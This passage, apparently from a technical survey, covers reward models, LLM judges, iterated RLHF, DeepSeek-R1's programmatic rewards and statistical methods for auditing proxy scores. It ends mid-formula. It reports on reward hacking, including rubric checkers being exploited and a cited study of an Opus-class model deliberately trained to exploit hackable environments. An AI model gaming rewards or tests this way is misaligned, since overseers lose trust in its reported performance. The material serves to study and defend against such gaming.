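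Mixing strong and weak judges can reduce the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But greater independence doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. On the RewardBench sample, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier judges from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

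A grader that uses different evidence may also help. Running a program or looking up a cited document can expose an error that two models would both overlook when reading the answer. The tests in METR's study missed some problems, but not necessarily the same ones a model would miss when reading the code.

Optimisation can make a rare error common, so developers should measure the correlation on answers from the optimised policy as well as ordinary ones. They should also test whether the judge detects the changes that matter for their target, and repeat both measurements when either model changes.

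All of this requires judgments or outcomes from outside the chain, since nobody can tell whether two graders share errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Adding more models doesn't remove that requirement, but it can help people choose which items to check. When two graders give opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong. Kohli's panel was right on only 63.1 percent of items where any judge dissented, so those items are worth checking. But the nine judges were also unanimously wrong on about 29 items, which a developer would miss if people checked only the disagreements.

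## Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments, or doing without one

Human judgments of a policy's answers go out of date as training changes the answers. Some developers collect new judgments during training and refit the reward model to them, which researchers call iterated RLHF. Others avoid learned reward models where they can, and train on tasks whose results a program can check.

### The steps of one round

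Each round of iterated RLHF repeats the whole procedure:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Labelers mark the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discards the old ones.
4. The developer fits a new reward model to the resulting data.
5. The developer chooses a starting policy. It may be the policy from the last round or the imitation-trained model that existed before any reinforcement learning.
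6. The training algorithm optimises that policy against the new reward model, and the next round starts with its answers.

Suppose the first reward model overrates bulleted lists, so the policy starts putting lists everywhere. In the next round, labelers compare answers full of lists and may prefer whichever has fewer. The new reward model can then learn to stop favouring lists. But if the policy now uses lists equally in every answer, new comparisons can't show what labelers think of them, though comparisons from earlier rounds still might.

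### An experiment with four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested the choices in steps 3 to 5 with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the labelers and compared answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setting, and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out prompts.

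| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | The latest round's, an equal sample from every round, or all of them | Using all of them gave the highest gold scores |
| Which reward to train against | The latest model's score, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or the score from one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with the smaller reward models. With the larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to the best method |
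| Where to start the policy | The imitation-trained model, the last policy, or a blend of earlier policies | The imitation-trained model was the most reliable |

Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero at that distance, whichever comparisons the researchers used. But the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. The average proxy and gold scores grew closer from round to round, but the two sets of scores still became less alike when the policy moved far enough.

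Pooling comparisons may help partly because it provides more of them. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the first had 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the first round may have been unusually easy to improve on. Freshness probably helped too, because a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did better than the first. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers.

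A better reward model did not always repair a damaged policy. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They blame the long training, which had made the policy's answers less varied. Blending policies produced steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the imitation-trained model avoids building on a damaged policy but discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds. A developer who plans to collect new labels should therefore keep an early copy of the policy.

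Theory also doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds of retraining will converge. Wolf and colleagues draw on research about predictions that change what they predict. In that work, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then refitting it gives the same reward model. One theorem guarantees that repeated refitting reaches a stable reward model, but it requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet that condition, since a slight change in scores can make a very different policy the best one.

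### How laboratories renew their labels

Companies were using iterated training before this experiment. In 2022 Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week with fresh human comparisons. Wolf and colleagues write that the aim was to correct the reward models at high scores, where they had little data and were unreliable, and that the team restarted from the imitation-trained model each time. Meta also collected human comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, and used the model's latest versions to write the answers being compared.

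A more recent project used a model to produce these labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged every pair four times, with the answers in random order. The team averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure the preferred answers were not longer overall than the rejected ones. These are sensible precautions against known biases in LLM judges, but none of the 66,000 preferences came from a person. The paper describes a single dataset and gives no schedule for renewing it.

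Three projects are too few to show what laboratories usually do, but they show why the number of labels and their collection date are not enough to judge a reward model. A developer who uses an LLM judge could renew the labels every day without gathering any new evidence about the target. Recent human judgments can also mislead, as the thumbs ratings used in the GPT-4o update did.

### When to go back to the real judgments

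Engineers faced a similar problem long before RLHF. An accurate simulation of the airflow around a turbine blade can take more than ten hours, so they simulate a few designs, fit a faster approximation to the results, and use it to search for a good design. The search may end at a false optimum, a design that scores best under the approximation but not under the accurate simulation. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, Jin considers this very likely when the search uses only the approximation, because a few samples can't make it accurate for every possible design.

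Jin also discusses programs that evolve art and music, using a person's opinion as the measure of quality. People soon tire of judging, so researchers have trained models of their opinions to take over, much as AI developers now do with reward models. Both works that Jin cites for this are also among the examples of searches that never returned to the original judgments.

Other searches return to the accurate simulation at fixed intervals, as Anthropic and Meta did with their weekly labels. Jin notes that a fixed interval isn't very practical because the approximation's accuracy can change a lot during a search, and large errors can make the search oscillate. The alternative is to decide when to return based on the approximation's recent performance.

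Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, give a rule for doing so. The engineer searches with the approximation, but only within a limited distance of the current design, then runs the accurate simulation on the result and calculates

r = real improvement / improvement predicted by the approximation.

With typical settings, the next step must be shorter if r is below 0.10 and may be longer if r is above 0.75. Between those values, the limit on step length stays about the same. The engineer adopts the new design only if the accurate simulation confirms that it is better. The engineer may also improve the approximation when r is low, or switch to one that needs less computation when r is high.

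A developer could apply the same rule to a reward model. Suppose that after a training run the new policy's answers score 0.8 higher than the old policy's on every prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the new answers 69 percent of the time. But when people compare 500 pairs, they prefer the new answer in 51 percent. The logarithm of those odds (51 to 49) is 0.04, so r = 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05. If the developer had limited the policy to a KL divergence of 10 from the old one, the next limit might be 5. The developer can also train the next reward model on the 500 comparisons.

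Human judgments make r much less certain than a simulation does. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so r could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.27. The developer can't be sure that the new policy is better, but can be confident that a longer step would be a mistake. A longer step would be justified only if people preferred the new answers about 65 percent of the time. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take nearly 10,000 comparisons.

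The KL penalty also limits how far a policy moves, but usually without this feedback. If the developer fixes β before training, the penalty is equally strong whether people like or dislike the new answers. Engineers use a similar device called a move limit, which they set and adjust by intuition. Alexandrov and colleagues accept that move limits can work but know of no proof that a search using them reaches a good design. They prove that a search using their own rule approaches a point where no small change would improve the true objective, at least to a first approximation. The proof requires the approximation to match both the value and the slope of the true objective at the current design. Refitting a reward model to the current policy's answers may bring it closer to meeting this requirement, but human comparisons don't supply slopes, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

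The choice of policy from which the penalty measures distance also matters. After Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model to suit a newer policy, they measure the penalty from that policy instead of the original one, because the refitted model is more accurate near it. In a summarisation test judged by a gold model, standard training beat the reference answers 59.6 percent of the time. Moving the reference point without refitting raised this to 67.5 percent, and doing both over three stages raised it to 71.7 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, although weakening the penalty alone did not achieve as much. These were single runs. Wolf and colleagues had poor results when they carried the policy forward, perhaps because theirs had already overoptimised against a weak reward model. Moving the reference point is safer after someone has checked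 that the newer policy is better.

### DeepSeek-R1's choice

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. The team had seen that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them, as iterated RLHF requires, would also take a lot of computing and complicate the training process.

The team first trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards that a program could calculate. The program compared the model's final answer with the known answer for mathematics problems, and ran the model's code on test cases for programming problems. The model received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. During training, accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

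A program that compares the model's answer with a known correct one doesn't have to generalize to unfamiliar answers as a reward model does. If the correct answer is 12, the comparison is as accurate at the end of training as at the start, however strange the model's reasoning has become, so the program needs no refitting when the policy changes.

DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning as well as correct answers, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the rewards did nothing to discourage. For R1, the team added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance. The team kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

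DeepSeek still needed learned rewards for general requests, but it limited their use. It applied preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, because the team had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. When the team used the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. The team could see this decline because a program can check code. Codeforces would not have shown a decline in how helpful the answers were to people who wanted advice.

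Stopping early seems to have protected R1's programming ability. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 before the last stage to 2029 after it. The evidence that R1 became more helpful is weaker. Its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format to label the reward model's training data. Part of the gain may therefore come from answers that suit this kind of automatic judging.

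### Critics trained on checkable tasks

Some developers train a critic, a model that assesses another model's work, on results from tasks that a program can check. They hope the critic will also get better at judging other work. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for its Kimi K2 model in 2025, and kept updating the critic as the model trained.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) describes a critic that reads a web page's requirements and code but can't run the page. A browser then tests which requirements the page meets, and training rewards the critic for having identified them correctly. Once the critic does this reliably, training also rewards critiques that make the page work better. Both rewards depend on what happens in the browser, and a browser test can't show whether the critic could judge an essay well.

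When no program can check the result, the critic's reward has to come from another source. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses an LLM judge. In one version, the reward is 1 if the judge rates the answer revised after the critique as better than the original, 0.5 if it rates the two about equal, and 0 if it rates the revision as worse. This training can keep the critic up to date with the policy, but it relies on the judge correctly identifying the better answer.

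A critic can also fail for reasons that updating won't fix. *RLVP* (2026) compared two ways to penalise an AI agent for breaking rules: a programmed rule and a critic that was the same model as the agent. On tasks where every attempt failed, training with the programmed rule worked for every random seed. Training with the critic had no effect, even though the critic caught every violation. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, so changes in the critic during training were not the cause. The paper attributes the failure to the critic's false alarms, which occurred at a rate of about 6 percent.

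A 6 percent false-alarm rate can produce many wrong penalties when violations are rare. If 2 actions in 100 break a rule, a critic that catches both and wrongly flags 6 percent of the others will raise about six false alarms, so about three quarters of the penalties would fall on actions that broke no rule. Even when given the rules, the critics almost never detected that an agent had overwritten a file without first reading it, and larger critics did no better. A program can find these overwrites by searching the agent's log.

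### Where programs can't reach

DeepSeek names writing as a task where it is hard to build a dependable reward. One response is to split the judgment into a list of specific criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model check each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. When weak models did the checking, the training score rose, but a stronger panel of models from other families did not confirm the gains. Stronger checkers greatly reduced this exploitation of the checker but did not end it.

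Even with the stronger checkers, training improved answers on completeness and other criteria that an answer meets by including something. But the answers also became less accurate, concise and relevant, and their overall quality fell when graders judged them without the rubric. This makes sense if an answer can meet most criteria by mentioning a point, because a longer answer can then meet more of them, and an added error doesn't lower the score unless a criterion penalizes it. The reference graders were also models. The researchers had calibrated them against medical and science experts but could not rule out that the graders shared some of the checkers' errors.

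A program may also be impossible to run where it would be most useful. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents that issue refunds or place orders. In a simulated shop, a program can compare the final database with the correct one, but a live business should not issue a real refund just to test whether an agent handles it properly.

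The paper proposes writing a judge's rubric using simulated cases with known outcomes, then applying it where the outcome is unavailable. On customer service tasks, the new rubric reduced the rate at which the judge passed failed attempts from 17.3 to 11.5 percent. That is a reduction of one third, not roughly half as the paper describes it, and a difference of only three attempts. The judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is slight so far.

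A program that checks a model's work is still a proxy. METR found that maintainers rejected many patches that had passed automated tests. Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more dangerous because it rewards a model whenever it finds one. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an Opus-class model (Opus is a line of Anthropic's Claude models) that was deliberately trained on many real training environments vulnerable to reward hacking and learned to exploit them. The paper presents this as a plausible picture of what ordinary training might have produced without the developers' considerable efforts to prevent and detect such hacks.

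Developers can at least read a programmed check and correct any fault they find, whereas a reward model's errors are hidden among millions of parameters. They can use the engineers' ratio here too, to find faults in the check. If training raises the share of patches that pass the tests by 20 percentage points but raises the share that maintainers would accept by only 1 point, the ratio is 0.05. Developers should then improve the tests before training the model further on them.

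## Auditing a proxy with a small sample of real judgments

Developers can often get thousands of automatic scores for the price of a few hundred human judgments. They can use those judgments to train a better scorer, or they can keep the scorer they have and use the judgments to check how accurate its scores are. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a procedure for the second option. It converts an LLM judge's scores into predictions of oracle labels, the costly reference judgments, and then tests those predictions on each new policy.

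### From judge scores to oracle labels

1. The judge scores a starting policy's answers, and the developer gets oracle labels, from 0 to 1, for a random sample of them.
2. The developer fits a function f that predicts the oracle label Y from the judge's score S. The function can also use a feature X of the answer, such as its length, because judges often favour long answers.
3. A new policy answers the same prompts, the judge scores its answers, and f converts the scores into predicted labels.
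4. The developer gets oracle labels for a small random sample of the new policy's answers and calculates the residual for each one, Y − f(S, X).
5. If the average residual is no further from zero than chance would explain, the developer goes on using f for this policy. Otherwise the developer refits f with labels from the new policy, or makes no claim about how good the policy is.

In its simplest form, f never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose answers with judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have average oracle labels of 0.50, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.75, with equally many answers at each score. The average label falls between 70 and 80, so the method assigns both scores the average of 0.62 and 0.58, which is 0.60.

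Now suppose the new policy gets higher scores, and f predicts an average label of 0.65. The developer labels 100 of the new policy's answers, and the labels average 0.58, although f predicted 0.65 for the same 100. The average residual is −0.07, so f overrates the new policy. This can happen even if the prompts and the judge are the same as before, because the new policy may write in a style that the judge scores higher than the oracle does.

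The test relies on a simple identity, which holds for any policy:

average oracle label − average predicted label = average residual.

The judge can therefore be biased or noisy, provided that f's errors cancel out over the policy's answers. The labels can also correct the estimate directly:

estimated value = average of f(S, X) over all answers + average of [Y − f⁻(S, X)] over labelled answers.

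Here f⁻ is f fitted without the answer in question, because the residual of an answer used in the fitting would look too small. When a policy fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit f rather than just add the average residual, which would correct the average but leave f wrong about particular kinds of answer.

### The surrogate index

The procedure adapts a method from economics for outcomes that take years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term results into one prediction of a long-term outcome. They call these short-term results surrogates, a term from medical trials that here means proxies. The method uses two datasets. One, from an experiment, records who received a treatment and their short-term results, while the other records short-term and long-term results for other people, but not who was treated.

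One of their examples is a policy of smaller school classes, with test scores as the short-term results and graduation as the long-term one. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the second dataset, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher rate. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, an increase of 4 percentage points.

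This estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Once researchers allow for what they know about people beforehand, who gets the treatment is as good as random.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results.
- **Comparability.** The same short-term results predict the same long-term outcome in both datasets.

Surrogacy is often doubtful. Smaller classes might raise later earnings through skills that tests don't measure, and the estimate would miss that effect. The problem can't be detected from the two datasets, because neither includes both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

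Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Using only the first six quarters of results from Riverside, they came close to the true long-term effect, and their estimate of the effect on employment had a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of the estimate from nine years of data. They propose building a "library" of indices that have passed such tests on earlier training programmes, which researchers could use to evaluate new ones.

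Other tests have been less favourable. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with actual results from nine long-running trials in development economics. The surrogate estimates were more precise but tended to be too low. Surrogates can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a product change could increase short-term engagement but reduce long-term retention if something unmeasured affects both.

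Landesberg and Narayan replace the surrogacy assumption with the residual test, which is possible because oracle labels for a new policy's answers are expensive but available now. A developer whose target is a user's health in ten years has no such labels and still has to rely on something like Athey and colleagues' assumptions.

### The experiment on chatbot answers

Landesberg and Narayan used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered each prompt:

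- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt;
- a clone of it with a different random seed;
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- the base model with a more elaborate system prompt;
- a policy with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano and the oracle was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer. The table averages results over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers.

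| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Typical error in a policy's value (0 to 1 scale) | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Scores converted by f | 91.8% | 0.022 | About 95% |
| Scores converted by f, using answer length | 94.4% | 0.026 | About 95% |

The version that used length ranked 99 percent of policy pairs correctly when it had all the prompts but labels for only 5 percent of them. That figure is less impressive because five policies make only ten pairs, four of which include the deliberately unhelpful policy and one of which compares the base policy with its own clone. The raw judge was already good at ranking, and most of the improvement came from accounting for length.

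The gain in estimating each policy's value was larger. Intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, because a large sample makes an interval narrow without removing the judge's bias. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error for 5,000 answers is about 0.006, far less than the typical error of 0.083. When the researchers converted the scores but treated f as exact, only 15 to 52 percent of intervals contained the true value. To reach about 95 percent, they resampled the prompts 2,000 times, refitted f each time, and used the corrected estimate. These figures for error and coverage leave out the unhelpful policy, for which f was known to fail.

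The residual test flagged the policy that had been told to mislead people and passed the other three new policies. The misleading policy's average residual was −0.31, so f overrated its answers by almost a third of the scale. This was an easy case, because anyone who read a few of those answers would have noticed the problem. The policy ranked last even with this error, so the test mattered for claims about its value but not its rank.

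A second experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini judged whether programs would pass their tests, included a less obvious failure. The oracle was the actual test result. Programs from the base policy, GPT-4o, passed 87.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini's own programs passed 80.9 percent. The average residual for GPT-4o-mini's programs was −0.065, the full difference between the two pass rates, so f had predicted that both models would do equally well. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a model judging its own work. A simpler explanation is that the judge could hardly tell working code from broken code. Deliberately buggy programs passed 56.0 percent of the time, and their residual of −0.280 implies that f had predicted 84 percent.

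### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 labels, the standard error of their average is 0.25/√100, or 0.025. A test at the 5 percent level raises an alarm if the average is more than 0.049 from zero. If f is off by 0.07 on average, the test raises an alarm about 80 percent of the time.

| Labels | Standard error | Shift found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a shift of 0.03 |
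|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 22% |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 40% |
| 400 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 67% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which is enough to detect large shifts but not small ones. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many labels, so developers should decide before the audit how large an error would change their decision. If a new policy beats the old one by 0.03 according to f, an audit of 100 labels can't confirm the improvement, even if the policy passes.

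A policy can also pass the audit when its true average residual isn't zero. If 100 labels give an average residual of −0.03, the policy passes, but the true average could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.02. It is safer to report that range and ask whether every value in it would be acceptable.

The test is weaker than it appears in the table for two reasons. First, a developer who tests four policies needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which lowers the chance of finding a shift of 0.07 with 100 labels from 80 to 62 percent. Second, the function f is itself an estimate. If the developer fitted it to 250 labels with the same spread, the standard error rises to about 0.030, and the chance of finding the same shift in a single policy falls to about 66 percent.

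The developer also has to decide how many labels to spend on fitting f. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for the most precise estimate on a fixed budget:

labelled answers / scored answers = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance).

The calibration variance measures the uncertainty from having few labels, and the evaluation variance measures the uncertainty from having few scored answers. The best share of answers to label is the product of two square roots, that of a score's cost divided by a label's cost and that of the calibration variance divided by the evaluation variance. In the experiment with 1,000 prompts, these were about 0.25 and 0.67, so 17 percent of the answers should have had labels instead of 5 percent. If a label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, as an expert's judgment easily might, the best share would be about 2 percent.

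Audits also add to the cost. Labelling all 25,000 answers with GPT-5 would have cost $55, while scoring them all with the judge and labelling 250 cost $4.05. Auditing the four new policies with 50 to 200 labels each would have added between $0.44 and $1.76. These sums are trivial when GPT-5 supplies the labels, but if people supplied them, the audits could easily cost more than fitting f.

### What an average can hide

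An average residual of zero can hide large errors that cancel out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, construct an extreme case. A judge estimates the probability that each answer is correct, giving half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On a new task, 75 percent of the low-scoring answers are correct and only 25 percent of the high-scoring ones. The residuals average 0.5 in the low-scoring half and −0.5 in the high-scoring half, so the overall average is zero and the judge passes a check of the average residual. A developer who used the scores to choose answers would choose the ones less likely to be correct.

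A judge can also pass the residual test when its scores don't depend on the answers. In the programming experiment, the two policies that passed the test had pass rates of 87.2 and 87.4 percent, almost the same as the base policy's 87.4. Both would still have passed if the judge's scores had not depended on the code and f had predicted the base rate for every program. The test therefore needs at least one policy whose quality is known to differ from the base policy's, so that the developer can see whether the predictions change accordingly.

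Developers who use scores for selection or training should check high scores most closely. Suppose the average residual is 0.01 for 95 percent of answers and −0.19 for the 5 percent with the highest scores. The overall average is zero, but best-of-n selection would take most of its answers from the overrated group. A random sample of 100 would include only about five of these answers, and their average residual would have a standard error of 0.11, so the overrating could easily be mistaken for chance.

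The developer could instead label 50 answers from the top 5 percent and 50 from the rest. The standard error for the top group then falls to 0.035, which makes an average of −0.19 unmistakable. To estimate the overall average, the developer weights the top group's result by 0.05 and the other group's by 0.95. The overall standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.034, a modest increase in exchange for a much more precise estimate for the answers that matter most.

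The sample must also come from the optimised policy, where exploits may no longer be rare. An audit of the starting policy would reveal almost nothing, because the fitting method makes the residuals on that policy's labelled answers average zero. Optimisation can also produce scores higher than any in the labelled data, where f has no labels to fit and repeats its highest prediction. Landesberg and Narayan suggest withholding claims about a policy's value if more than 5 percent of its scores fall outside the labelled range and f is flat at the edges.

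### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a more general method for combining a few labels with many predictions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. To estimate an average, PPI takes the mean prediction over all answers and adds the mean of label minus prediction over the labelled ones. Landesberg and Narayan's corrected estimate has the same form, but PPI can use any predictions, without fitting f first.

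PPI removes the judge's bias however bad the judge is, as long as people label a random sample of the answers being evaluated. The developer therefore needs labels from every policy and makes the correction each time, whether or not it is necessary. The residual test checks whether the developer can rely on an earlier correction and so use fewer labels for the next policy.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the predictions count:

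estimate = mean label + λ × (mean prediction for all answers − mean prediction for labelled answers).

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. Suppose the labelled sample happens to contain easy questions, so that the judge's scores are higher there than elsewhere. The bracket is then negative, and the formula lowers the estimate to compensate.

How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and labels. With plenty of unlabelled answers and the best choice of λ, the estimate has 1 − ρ² times the variance of one based on labels alone. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 81 percent, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25 percent. If predictions and labels have equal variance, ordinary PPI has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the labels-only estimate, so it is less precise than using the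 labels alone when ρ is below 0.5.

Many judges agree with people too weakly to save many human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences with people's votes on chatbot answers and found that they agreed 68.34 percent of the time. If each side wins half the votes, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which would save about 13 percent of the human labels. To address this, the researchers propose training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and concentrating on those comparisons.

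Most versions of PPI also assume that earlier votes don't affect which items people label next. A leaderboard may break this assumption by showing people more comparisons between models that are close together. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends PPI to that case.

### When a correction stops working

A correction can fail even if the judge behaves as before, because the meaning of a score depends on what share of answers are good. Suppose a judge approves 80 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones, and half of the starting policy's answers are good. Then 67 percent of the answers it approves are good, as are 25 percent of those it rejects. A function f fitted to this policy converts an approval to 67 percent and a rejection to 25 percent.

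Training then raises the share of good answers to 70 percent. The judge now approves 68 percent of answers, and f predicts a value of 0.68 × 0.67 + 0.32 × 0.25, or about 0.53. The policy has improved by 20 percentage points, but f's prediction has risen by only 3 points. An audit would show this error as an average residual of 0.17.

An older correction, which William Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, avoids this error. It starts from the judge's approval rates for good and bad answers, which don't depend on how many answers are good:

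share of good answers = (share approved − approval rate for bad answers) / (approval rate for good answers − approval rate for bad answers).

Here that gives (0.68 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or the correct 0.70. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. When they fitted f to data with 30 percent positive labels, while the test data had about 51 percent, its estimates were 0.14 too low. The older method's estimates stayed within 0.007 of the correct value. But the older method makes less use of the judge's scores, and when the two datasets matched, its margins of error were about nine times as wide as those of the method using f.

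Moving a correction to a different subject is harder, because the judge's approval rates may change as well. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested corrections across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. Thirteen judges gave the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, in 1,176 combinations of judge, tasks and answering model. They called a transfer harmful if the corrected probabilities were less accurate than the raw ones. The table shows the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small judges.

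| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, which makes all probabilities more or less extreme | 13% harmful | 9% harmful |
| Platt scaling, which can also shift them all up or down | 34% harmful | 12% harmful |

Platt scaling probably transferred badly because its shift reflects how many answers were correct on the original task. In about a fifth of the fits, the correction gave every answer nearly the same probability, regardless of the judge's score. For four somewhat larger judges, whose raw probabilities were already better and left less room for improvement, Platt scaling from another task was harmful in 55 percent of transfers.

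The researchers also looked for warning signs of harm and found that the judge's raw error on the 16 labelled answers was a better predictor than the difference in accuracy between the two tasks. That difference had a correlation with harm of only 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and the correlation fell to 0.09 with answers from a different model.

Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that can prove a correction has failed, but it needs many labels. It takes the difference in accuracy and subtracts an allowance for the uncertainty in each quantity it uses. With 1,024 labels from each task, these allowances still added up to 0.33, and the certificate detected only 13 percent of the failures. Developers with a small budget would do better to use 16 labels to refit the correction.

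Each task had only 40 questions, so the result of any single transfer is very uncertain, and most of the judges were small. More accurate probabilities didn't guarantee better decisions. When the researchers accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.5, a Platt correction fitted on other tasks cut the share accepted from 74 to 37 percent and made the decisions worse on average. A developer who changes what the scores mean has to reset any threshold that uses them.

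### Choosing which answers people label

Random sampling is simple and fair, but a small sample may be unrepresentative by chance. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce that risk when estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Other language models first score all the answers, which costs little. A program then draws 20 random samples, each as large as the developer can afford to have people label. It calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models on each sample and keeps the one where this agreement is closest to their agreement on the full set. People then label only that sample.

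Across 15 datasets, *Metric Match* reduced the average error by 18.7 percent compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5 percent fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy. For one medical dataset, the researchers estimated the saving in experts' time at $1,041.67. The benefit was smaller for deciding only whether a judge was good enough to use, where *Metric Match* did better than random selection in 65 percent of comparisons.

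The method assumes that a sample typical of agreement among models is also typical of agreement with people. This assumption could fail if the models make the same mistakes, because their scores would not show that the sample contained too few of the answers they all misjudge. The method also estimates a correlation, which does not change if a judge overrates every answer by the same amount. For a residual test, it is safer to select answers at random within groups, such as high-scoring and low-scoring answers, because the developer then knows each answer's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly.

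### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the probability that the proxy has gone wrong since the last check, d the chance that the check would reveal it, and L the loss if nobody notices. The check also has a cost C and a probability a of a false alarm, which would cost F in delay and extra work. The developer should check if

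p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × a × F.

Suppose 100 human labels cost $5 each, so C is $500. The check finds a fault 80 percent of the time, and a missed fault would cost $50,000. The probability of a false alarm is 5 percent, and each one costs $5,000. The two sides are equal when p is about 1.9 percent. If the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the proxy has gone wrong, the check prevents an expected loss of $2,000 for about $740. If the chance is 1 percent, it prevents an expected loss of $400 for about $750, so skipping it is better.

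The same reasoning gives a schedule. If a proxy has a small probability h of failing each week, and each week of unnoticed failure costs W, the cheapest interval between checks is roughly

√(2C / (h × W)) weeks,

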